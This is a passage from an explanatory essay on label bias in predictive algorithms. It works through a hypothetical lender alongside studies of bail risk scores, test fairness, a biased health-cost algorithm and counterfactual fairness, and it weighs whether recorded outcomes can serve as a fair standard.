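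The evidence for this last step is thin. Mayson says researchers know very little about which measures stop an individual from committing serious crime, and argues that support is at least as promising as electronic monitoring. She cites an estimate that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduce the murder rate by 9 percent, but that estimate is for whole communities, not individuals. Her hope that support will reduce crime depends on these figures, though her argument from the nature of risk does not.

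### The same forecast in care and in detention

Whether an accurate forecast helps or harms people depends largely on how the scores are used. The lender's two-score model gives the low score to 60 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. If the lender refuses everyone with a low score, 240 people in B who would have repaid get no loan. If a charity instead uses the scores to offer free debt advice, the same low scorers receive help, and those 240 people get advice they turn out not to need. Mayson similarly argues that unequal false positive rates among defendants matter less if a high-risk rating leads to support.

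Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a medical example with data on about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. A programme of extra care has room for about 1,000 of them, and a model predicts who will have high medical costs. If the programme enrols the patients with the highest predicted risk, 205 of those enrolled are Black and 758 go on to have high costs. Requiring equal false negative rates for the two groups reduces these figures to 113 and 747. Black patients are more likely to have high costs, so the requirement raises the risk threshold for enrolling them and lowers it for white patients.

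The advantage depends on which group has more of the predicted outcome. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs, and equalising error rates would have enrolled more of them. Cost is also a poor stand-in for need, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed with the same data.

When courts use risk forecasts to decide whom to detain, defendants with high forecasts lose their liberty, so a group with more recorded crime bears more of the burden. More accurate forecasts can reduce that burden. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on bail in New York which found that judges could in principle jail 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime if they detained the riskiest defendants first. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates and would have benefited most. But the city could also use the better forecasts to jail as many people as before and reduce crime.

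Even an accurate forecast gives limited guidance on how policy should address injustice, which also requires evidence about causes. In the care programme, a patient's number of chronic conditions was only weakly correlated with the programme's estimated benefit (r = 0.05). Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm whose hostility to women lowers their productivity. A model can predict how women will perform there but not how they would perform if the firm changed.

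### When the record is not the outcome of interest

Hedden's coins have their true chances printed on them, and anyone can see how they land. Crime records are much less informative. Mayson cites FBI figures showing that in 2017 police cleared 45.6 percent of violent offences and 17.6 percent of property offences by arrest. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police have arrested black people for it much more often. The same score, calibrated to arrests, can therefore correspond to different risks of offending in different groups.

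People who hold this view reply that developers should choose a better outcome to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a police force that selects recruits by predicted arrests will get officers who make arrests, and may miss those who build trust with residents. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prefer arrests for violent crime to arrests for any crime, because the racial mix of people arrested for violence is close to the mix that victims report. They consider loan default even closer to what the decision-maker wants to know.

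Mayson is more cautious. Arrests could match reports and still be an inaccurate measure of offending if, for example, white communities report domestic violence less often. She praises Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for concluding that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

These replies justify predicting the outcomes that actually occur, Y*. They justify using the labels Y only where there is evidence that Y matches Y*. Valuing accuracy gives no reason to reproduce the errors in history (b), where the lender lost payment records. The case for using recorded outcomes is therefore much stronger for a well-kept loan file than for arrests.

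### Taking part in an injustice

Another objection would remain even if the records were better. In history (c), 400 people in group B really do default because redlining left their families with less. A lender that refuses them loans adds to a disadvantage that earlier lenders created. Some writers call this compounding injustice.

Hedden replies that the unfairness may lie in society or in the decision rather than in the prediction. He compares the problem to congestion pricing, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city would do better to cut these drivers' income tax than to exempt them from the charge. Corbett-Davies and colleagues likewise allow a policymaker to set different thresholds for different groups, perhaps because detaining a single parent does more harm than detaining someone without children. Mayson largely accepts the objection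 as it applies to restraint, which is one reason she prefers support.

If the lender lowered the threshold for group B, it would lose an average of $120 a loan unless someone else covered the loss. Hedden concedes that the best remedies may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a predictor often cannot change the law or control how its customers use the predictor. He thinks that in at least some such cases there is good reason to alter or abandon even a fair algorithm. His defence of accurate prediction therefore does not settle what a lender should do when no government is willing to pay the $120.

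## The view that a label is a measurement and can be repaired

When records are wrong, as with the lost payments in history (b), many researchers treat the label as a measurement. Someone who doubts a thermometer can test it against another one, correct its readings or buy a better one. These researchers argue that a developer can do much the same when the label Y fails to track the target Y*.

### The criterion problem in test fairness

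Psychologists faced this problem in the 1960s. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring and in federally funded education, researchers began to ask whether hiring and admissions tests were biased. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, show that by 1976 these researchers had worked out many of the fairness measures now used in machine learning. They judged a test by how well it predicted a later outcome, called the criterion, which for a college admissions test was usually grades. The test score corresponds to the prediction Ŷ, and the criterion to the label Y.

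T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. Her definition uses a single line that predicts grades from test scores for all students. The test is biased if one group's grades are consistently above or below the line. For instance, if the line predicts a grade average of 3.0 at a certain score, but black students with that score average 3.3, the test underrates them. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias.

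Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to earn. By Cleary's definition, the test was biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may instead have been biased against black students, but less so than the grades were. Comparing scores with grades measures only the gap between them, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

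In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that the whole discussion had assumed the criterion was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who succeed should be the same in every group. The lender's model with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 approved 800 people in group A, where 800 repaid, for a ratio of 1. In group B it approved 400, and the records show that 600 repaid, for a ratio of 0.67. But if 800 people in B repaid, as in history (b), the ratio is 0.5. Thorndike's measure, like Cleary's, therefore depends on a sound criterion.

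Research on these measures largely stopped after 1976, without an agreed definition of a fair test. Work on individual test questions lasted longer. Its main method, differential item functioning, compares people of equal ability from different groups and flags a question if one group answers it correctly less often. Testers cannot observe ability directly, so they use each person's score on the whole test instead. This method can find a question that disadvantages a group more than the other questions do. But if every question disadvantages a group equally, the group's total scores are also too low, and no question is flagged.

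### Reliability and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the tools that psychologists and other social scientists use for measuring constructs to the debate about algorithms. Constructs are concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers measure a construct by observing other things and making assumptions about how these relate to it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms attributed to algorithms arise when developers forget these assumptions and treat what they observed as the construct itself.

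Their simplest example is height. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. But suppose the heights come from dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles will not remove these errors, and the data will overstate the difference in height between men and women. Label bias works the same way.

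A measure is reliable if measuring the same thing again gives a similar result. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their students' test results. Clifford's teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A British benefits system had a similar flaw. It added up each claimant's pay over a month that began on the date of the claim, so it could count wages paid on 30 March and 29 April as a single month's income and cut the person's benefits. Its developers could have found the problem by trying different starting dates.

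Validity concerns whether the measurement captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as always a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table gives six, with examples based on theirs.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive and a barista should differ in socioeconomic status |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records omit crimes that police never solve and include false arrests |
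| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Predicted health costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
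| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | A measure of socioeconomic status should be associated with health |

The seventh aspect concerns the consequences of using the measure, including its effects on society.

None of these checks is sufficient alone. COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other tools that predict arrest, but that agreement would provide no evidence about crimes that don't lead to arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the list beyond risk scores, to language models that people use as judges.

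### Two assumptions about what nobody can observe

Most of these checks need some other evidence about the construct. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, consider what a developer has to assume without such evidence. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities that a decision should rest on; the observed space, which contains the available measurements; and the decision space, which contains the possible outcomes. A college might want to admit students with grit but have only their answers to a survey about it. Friedler and colleagues apply the distinction to a model's inputs, but it fits labels equally well, with Y* in the construct space and Y in the observed space.

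Their first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the differences between people in the data closely match the real differences between them. If so, a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar data similarly. Yes-or-no decisions will still separate some nearly identical applicants, because a cut-off has to fall somewhere.

The second assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities in the construct space. Any large gap between groups in the data must then come from how people measured those qualities. Friedler and colleagues prove that under this assumption a decision-maker can avoid discrimination by giving every group similar outcomes, however distorted the measurements are. This is a justification for statistical parity.

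Each policy can go wrong if the other assumption is true. In history (a), the flood left 400 people in group B unable to repay, so equal approval rates would mean lending to 200 people who default. In history (b), 80 percent of both groups repaid, so the second assumption is correct and the lender can justify approving 800 people in each group. But the assumption doesn't identify which 800 people in B repaid. If the lender approves the 600 people in B labelled "repaid" and fills the other 200 places at random from the rest, it will on average choose 100 people who repaid and 100 who defaulted, so it would do much better to find the missing records.

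Friedler and colleagues also allow a different reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may really differ, but the decision should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances beyond people's control. The mathematics is the same, but the assumption is now a claim about justice, which no measurement could refute. Corinna Hertweck and colleagues later extended the framework to distinguish the two readings.

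### Health costs and health needs

In medicine, researchers can sometimes compare a label with something much closer to its target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which studied a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The tool is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicts how much each patient's care will cost.

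Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

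The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit against its own label, cost, would have found little wrong. But Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients in the sample averaged 1.90 chronic conditions and $8,442 in costs, or roughly $4,400 per condition. White patients averaged 1.20 conditions and $7,540 in costs, or roughly $6,300 per condition.

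Counting chronic conditions may miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who see doctors less often. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is even wider than the measured one. At the same score, Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as poorer laboratory results.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation relied on how sick patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance, so the researchers also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number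 of active chronic conditions.

The tool's manufacturer then tested it on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer and the researchers built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This version reduced one measure of bias, the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had at the same score, by more than 80 percent. The change required only using a different column of the data as the label, without a new learning method or a fairness constraint.

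Standard validity checks might not have caught the mistake. Jacobs and Wallach use this case to illustrate failures of content, discriminant and predictive validity, but *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved the tool, because cost is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. They can both be right, since cost is a valid measure of the care people use but not of the care they need. The result of the check therefore depends on whether someone has first stated what the label is supposed to measure.

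### Knee pain and the choice of target

A label from experts can also miss part of what matters to patients. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, studied osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The cause could lie outside the knee, or it could be knee damage that the grade does not capture.

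Training a model to reproduce the radiologists' grades would not show which of these explanations is correct. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported. The standard grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. This suggests that the images contain information about pain that the grades leave out. That matters for treatment because doctors use severity grades when deciding who should have a knee replacement. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and reported pain is itself a measurement that depends on how people describe what they feel.

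Replacing a label does not help if the new one measures the wrong outcome. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, by the philosopher Eran Tal (2023), describes a mismatch between the outcome defined in a dataset and the one a decision-maker has in mind. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they acted differently, but records show only what happened under the treatment people received. Tal argues that this mismatch would remain even with complete data and no health disparities, and that it makes models look more accurate than they are for the decision at hand.

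The care programme has this problem too. Its managers want to know who would benefit from extra care, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that this requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Health systems avoid the difficulty by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. In the data that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used, however, the number of chronic conditions was almost unrelated to estimated benefit. That number is a better measure of need than cost is, but it may not be a good measure of benefit. Similarly, the lender's records show whether people repaid on the terms they got, but not whether a defaulter would have repaid with smaller payments over a longer period.

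### When more information makes a prediction worse

Often there is no better label. No police force, for example, can replace its arrest records with a complete list of offences. But a developer can still choose which features to use. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the usual advice to include every feature that improves the prediction can fail when the label is biased.

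Let X be the features already in a model, and let Z be one that the developer might add. Both versions of the model predict the label Y, such as arrest:

simple prediction = E[Y | X]

complex prediction = E[Y | X, Z]

Now compare their squared errors against the target Y*, such as offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

error of complex − error of simple = gain − 2 × E[Cov(complex prediction, Y* | X)]

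The gain, which is never negative, is the amount by which adding Z reduces the squared error in predicting the label. The covariance is positive when, among people with the same X, those with higher complex predictions tend to have higher values of Y*. If the label and the target are identical, the covariance equals the gain, so the difference is minus the gain and the extra feature helps. If the covariance is zero or negative, the difference cannot be negative, so the extra feature cannot help and will usually do harm.

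A corollary gives a simpler rule when the prediction is linear in Z. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs.

Their main example is a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose two people each have four past arrests, and the police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first person's neighbourhood and one in ten in the second's, so the first has committed about 20 offences and the second about 40. Suppose also that the average among defendants is 30, and that each person's number of offences moves halfway back towards that average over the next period.

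| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Estimated past offences | 20 | 40 |
| Expected future offences | 25 | 35 |
| Expected future arrests | 5 | 3.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. If it also uses their neighbourhoods, it correctly predicts that police will arrest the first person more often. But anyone who reads the score as a risk of offending will then rank the two in the wrong order.

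The result depends on how neighbourhood relates to behaviour. In the researchers' simulations, adding neighbourhood to the model always improved its prediction of arrest, and worsened its prediction of offending only when neighbourhood had little effect on offending. They also used records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. These records included rearrests but not undetected crime, so the researchers simulated offending under different assumptions. The simple model, which left out neighbourhood, predicted offending better if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record. The complex model, which included it, did better if they offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data alone which was true.

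Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a more direct test on health data, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other left out past costs and demographic details and used the remaining 128. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A developer who has only a biased label can therefore sometimes repair part of the damage by choosing different inputs.

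If the label differs from the target only by random noise independent of the features, the usual advice holds and extra information helps. A developer therefore needs a theory of how the errors arose. Algorithms that try to correct biased labels directly depend on similar assumptions.

### Separating the errors of human labellers

When people produce the labels, their disagreements offer clues about what needs repair. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

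Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the shared meaning of the item, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable interpretation of it. For example, two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. βⱼ stands for ambiguity or difficulty that affects everyone, ρᵢ for an annotator's lasting tendencies, such as missing sarcasm, and σᵢⱼₜ for passing influences such as tiredness. It makes sense to speak of one correct label if δᵢⱼ is close to zero, but if it is large, a majority vote discards real differences of interpretation.

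Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, the odds of error were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for clear ones. But the odds were lower for ambiguous items when an error meant an answer that the annotator who gave it no longer accepted.

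Some annotators were also consistently stricter than others, and some pairs regularly accepted each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual ground truths fit this task better than a single shared one. That conclusion is tentative because the study covered four annotators and one task. The researchers also used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items, which partly explains why those items were strongly linked to departures from the consensus. Two people may also agree regularly because they use the same shortcut rather than because they share a considered view.

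Knowing the source of the variation can still help a developer choose a repair. Clearer instructions may resolve an ambiguous item, while lasting differences of interpretation are a reason to keep everyone's labels instead of only the majority's. But the method depends on disagreement. If all essay graders mark one group down by the same amount, their marks will agree, and the model will include the shared prejudice in μⱼ.

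### A better measure of an unjust outcome

Correcting the lender's records would close the gap in history (b) but not in history (c), where the records are already correct. Better measurement there would only make the lender more certain that 400 people in group B defaulted.

Repairing the health care label worked partly because Black patients had greater needs than the original label showed, and because a high score got them help. In history (c), an accurate label leads to refusals for people in group B.

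Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, consider a similar case, in which employers discriminate against disabled people and so make it harder for them to repay loans. They suggest using a causal model to estimate how people might have repaid without that discrimination. This estimate could be useful, but the lender will receive only what people actually repay. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed concept from disputes about what the concept should be, which they regard as disputes about values. The choice between actual and hypothetical repayment is a dispute about values, and no test of reliability can settle it.

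Test researchers knew of this limit before Cleary defined test bias. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who wrote in 1961 that tests used to compare groups can directly show only how the groups "differ under existing cultural conditions."

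## The view that an accurate label can record an injustice

In history (c), the labels are accurate. Redlining left people in group B with less to fall back on, and 400 of the 1,000 did default. Some philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists argue that labels like these can be the wrong standard for a model even though they are all true. They disagree about what should replace the labels, and about whether to change the prediction or only what the lender does with it.

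### Life's bias

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) distinguishes two ways a gap between groups can enter a dataset. Measurement bias arises when the method of measuring people makes groups look more different than they are. "Life's bias" is whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability, such as differences in schooling or in parents' income and connections. Friedler and colleagues' scheme of spaces starts with the qualities a decision should rest on. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

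They illustrate the distinction with a lending example from Reuben Binns. Suppose credit histories show that women repay less often than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which would be measurement bias. Or more women than men may be single parents, which makes repayment harder. The histories would then be accurate, and the gap would come from life's bias.

Hertweck and colleagues first build a case for treating histories (b) and (c) alike. Refusing a loan to applicants in history (b) seems unfair because they are not responsible for their low scores, which result from the lender losing their payments. Refusing applicants in history (c) seems unfair for the same reason, since they did not choose to have parents whom banks had turned away. This suggests that a model should satisfy statistical parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and the gap between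 them comes from measurement bias or from life's bias that is unjust.

The word "unjust" is needed because some life's bias seems harmless or even desirable. If parents in one culture read more bedtime stories to their children, the children may do better on tests, and many people would see no injustice in that. Health services may also affect how people's potential develops by spending more on screening a population that is prone to a genetic disease. A developer therefore needs a theory of justice to apply the rule. Luck egalitarians condemn every inequality for which people are not responsible, whereas Rawls accepts some inequalities that reflect natural talent. Hertweck and colleagues point out that much of the inequality in the United States would still be unjust under both theories.

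They then reject the rule, using two invented cases. In one, discrimination has left mothers in the green group too poor to move away from polluting factories, so more of their children will develop a severe disorder. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows which children need it. The green group gets the treatment more often, which violates statistical parity. Equalising the rates would mean leaving some sick children untreated or giving some healthy ones migraines. Nobody has reason to want a different decision, even though unjust life's bias produced the gap.

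The other case involves rescue drones after a flood. Each flight saves more people in the crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. A system that maximises lives saved gives an orange person ten times a green person's chance of rescue. No injustice determined where people live, but Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still requires making the two groups' chances more equal, even though this would save fewer lives. They concede that this example is less convincing than the one about the disorder, since many people would choose to save as many lives as possible.

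Knowing that redlining caused the lender's gap is therefore not enough to justify equal approval rates, because the justification also depends on what the decision gives each person. Hertweck and colleagues argue that many apparent benefits are not good for everyone who gets them, since a student can be worse off at a university that is too demanding. A loan, like the treatment, may also harm some recipients, such as borrowers who cannot repay it.

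### Conservative and radical systems

Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, describes the choice in political terms. A conservative system preserves the existing social and economic order, whatever its designers' politics, while a radical one works to change it. Zajko finds that writers on AI use "bias" to mean either inaccuracy or anything unwanted, and that developers have concentrated on inaccuracy because better data and models can reduce it. A perfect copy of the labels in history (c) would have no inaccuracy but a good deal of unwanted bias. Zajko calls such cases "unequal ground truth", a phrase the legal scholar Philipp Hacker used in 2018.

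A later version of this argument, from Zajko's 2022 article in *Sociology Compass*, has reached policy writing. Zajko writes about developers who treat the reality outside their models as the ground truth. If that reality is deeply unjust, they have to decide whether their algorithms should "accurately reproduce inequality or work to change it". *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, a paper by Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues from the EU-funded NoBIAS project, quotes this passage and credits Zajko, as does Ferrara.

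Alvarez and colleagues also make the stronger claim that ground truth is a "myth" and does not exist in an unjust society. Zajko's question does not support this, because an algorithm can reproduce inequality accurately only if there are facts about the inequality to reproduce. Much of the evidence Alvarez and colleagues give for the claim concerns incomplete data, such as undetected crimes and rejected applicants whose repayment nobody observed. These gaps are good reasons to doubt particular labels, but in history (c) the lender knows who defaulted, and the dispute is over what to do about it.

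Zajko accepts that parts of the existing order are worth keeping, but objects that conservative design is the default, so developers rarely have to defend it. A lender that treats applicants with the same savings alike offers a kind of equal opportunity, but it preserves every inequality that affected their savings before they applied. Zajko also doubts that a system could separate what people chose from what their circumstances imposed, since there is no age at which someone becomes independent of family, schooling and luck. This is a problem for the argument from responsibility, which depends on that separation.

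The contrast does little to help the lender choose between applicants. Zajko expects a fairer algorithm to have only a superficial effect on deep inequalities, and puts more hope in redistribution and in removing automated decisions from some processes. Even removing bias may not achieve much, because, as Zajko points out, predatory lenders could target everyone equally in a world without it.

### Compounding injustice and patterned inequality

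The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in a series of papers, including *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), that people who did not cause an injustice can still wrong its victims by compounding it. In her view, people compound an injustice when they take a past wrong, or its effects, as a reason to do something that leaves the victim even worse off. In history (c), the lender refuses people because their low savings make default likely, and their savings are low because of redlining. The refusal can therefore wrong them even if the forecast is accurate and the lender had no part in redlining.

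Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling but gives a different reason. Inequality does special harm when it follows race, gender or another trait that people notice and care about. Employers who see that a trait goes with weaker skills start to judge applicants by the trait. People with the trait then expect rejection and have less reason to acquire the skills, which confirms the employers' belief. Segregation adds to the harm because people whose friends and neighbours are also struggling have fewer contacts who can help them. Stigma makes the rest of society less inclined to address the inequality. On this account, selecting accurately for merit can do harm by reproducing the pattern, even if the decision-maker knows exactly how each candidate would perform.

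The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same refusal. In history (a), a flood caused the defaults in group B, so there is no earlier wrong for the lender to compound. Eidelson's objection could still apply if B is a racial minority, since refusing 400 of its members would strengthen the link between race and poverty. If a fraudster stole all the savings of a single applicant in group A, that applicant could complain of compounded injustice, but the refusal would hardly affect any pattern between groups.

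Eidelson considers the objection from patterned inequality more plausible as moral theory and a better explanation of anti-discrimination norms. A lender could also apply it more easily, without having to trace each applicant's savings back to a particular wrong. But the objection depends on effects. If more lending to group B leads to more defaults, the extra lending could strengthen the pattern it was meant to weaken.

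Neither argument requires the lender to alter its labels. Eidelson cites a finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the most accurate predictor and set different thresholds. Eidelson agrees on this point with people who defend recorded outcomes as the standard for prediction. They can still disagree about how much profit or selection accuracy a decision-maker should give up.

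### Treating like cases alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that an accurate model can also be unfair as a procedure. They start from the principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and imagine a mortgage company whose model predicts default very reliably. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another is a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. A third has had no such disadvantages but presents the same credit risk. The model gives all three the same score.

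If credit risk is the only relevant similarity, the company has treated like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the reason for the risk is also relevant, so in their view the company has treated different cases as if they were the same. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2012) gave computer scientists a formal version of the principle, which requires that people who are close together on some measure of distance receive similar decisions. The formula doesn't specify the measure, so someone has to decide whether the distance between the single mother and the third applicant is zero.

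Leaving race and gender out of the model would not make the procedure fair, partly because other features, even local temperature, can stand in for race. Formerly redlined neighbourhoods in the United States are hotter on average because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so a model that used temperature could pick up the effects of redlining. Removing race and gender also makes it harder for the company to see how far injustice has shaped its scores.

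Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach therefore ask people who use such systems to consider how injustice has affected an applicant's case, avoid forming hasty beliefs from the model's output, and suspend judgement while they gather more information if the evidence is uncertain. The lender, for example, might find out why an applicant has no savings before treating the score as decisive.

Caution helps most when more information could change the forecast. In history (c), an inquiry might confirm that an applicant will probably default and that redlining is the reason. The lender would understand the case better but would still have to decide whether to lend. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do not endorse a particular theory of what a just outcome would be, and they say that no algorithm can settle that question.

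### Predicting repayment in a just world

Some computer scientists try to build the answer into the prediction, by estimating what would have happened without the injustice. The best-known version comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues. A model is counterfactually fair to someone in group B with features x if

P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

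Here Ŷ(G←A) is what the model's decision would have been if this person had belonged to group A and everything that depends on group membership had changed to match. Ŷ(G←B) is the decision for the same person as a member of B.

If the developer only replaces "B" with "A" in the person's file, the savings listed there will still be those of someone whose parents could not buy a house. To work out what the savings would have been, the developer needs a causal model, usually a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs no such diagram but does not account for effects that pass through other features.

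Kusner and colleagues tested their approach by predicting the first-year grades of about 21,800 American law students. They assumed that grades and test scores depend partly on an unobserved quality, "knowledge", that is unrelated to race and sex. One of their models estimated each student's knowledge and predicted grades from that alone. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary model that used race, sex, test scores and college grades. They measured both errors against the grades students actually received. If injustice affected those grades, a model that removes its influence should fit them less well. The larger error therefore does not show that the estimates of knowledge were wrong, and no accuracy score could show that they were right.

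The result in the lending example depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.4 reflect only whether an applicant has high or low savings, and that without redlining group B would have had the same savings as group A.

| Group B | High savings (90% repay) | Low savings (40% repay) | Total who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 400 people, 360 repay | 600 people, 240 repay | 600 |
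| Without redlining | 800 people, 720 repay | 200 people, 80 repay | 800 |

The just-world repayment rate is 80 percent, the same as in group A. But the lender has to score individuals, and the table does not identify which 400 of the 600 people with low savings would have had high savings. If the lender gives each of them the same two-in-three chance, their score is

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.73

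This is just below the lender's cut-off of 0.75, so it would still refuse all 600.

Ludwig Bothmann and colleagues make a different assumption. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) proposes training models for a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. A later method adjusts the data so that each person keeps the same rank within their group. The 400 people with the most savings among the 600 would then move into the high-savings category, score 0.9 and get loans, so the decision on their applications depends on a choice between two assumptions that nobody can test. In the actual world, each still has a 40 percent chance of repaying, so about 240 would default.

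### Which causes to remove, and who decides

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form removes every effect of group membership. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), remove only the effects that travel along causal paths the analyst considers unfair. They make predictions from a probability distribution that stays as close as possible to the data while keeping the effect along those paths close to zero. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues likewise use causal diagrams to block the paths they regard as discriminatory.

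Suppose redlining caused half of the 20-point gap in repayment and the flood caused the other half. Two lenders score people only by group. One adjusts for both causes and gives everyone in B a score of 0.8, while the other adjusts only for redlining and gives them 0.7. At a cut-off of 0.75, the first lender approves all 1,000 people in B and the second approves none. The repayment data can't show which lender is right, because that depends on whether people should bear the cost of a flood themselves.

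Bothmann and colleagues accept that somebody has to make this choice, and they hold that society or the law determines which attributes to protect, while the developer works from that decision. But the law is unlikely to specify whether savings, neighbourhood or job history should count as an unfair path, so much of the choice may fall to the developer. Alvarez and colleagues report a similar criticism of EU policy documents, that relying on technical fixes for bias leaves designers to settle complex political questions.

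Developers also have to say how strong each unfair effect is. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write their assumptions as logical rules with probabilities attached. One type of rule covers "historical bias", and the paper's example is people who default more often because discrimination lowered their incomes. The researchers tested this type on synthetic data in which they had set the strength of the bias. Given the correct strength, their method was nearly as accurate and as fair as a model trained on unbiased data.

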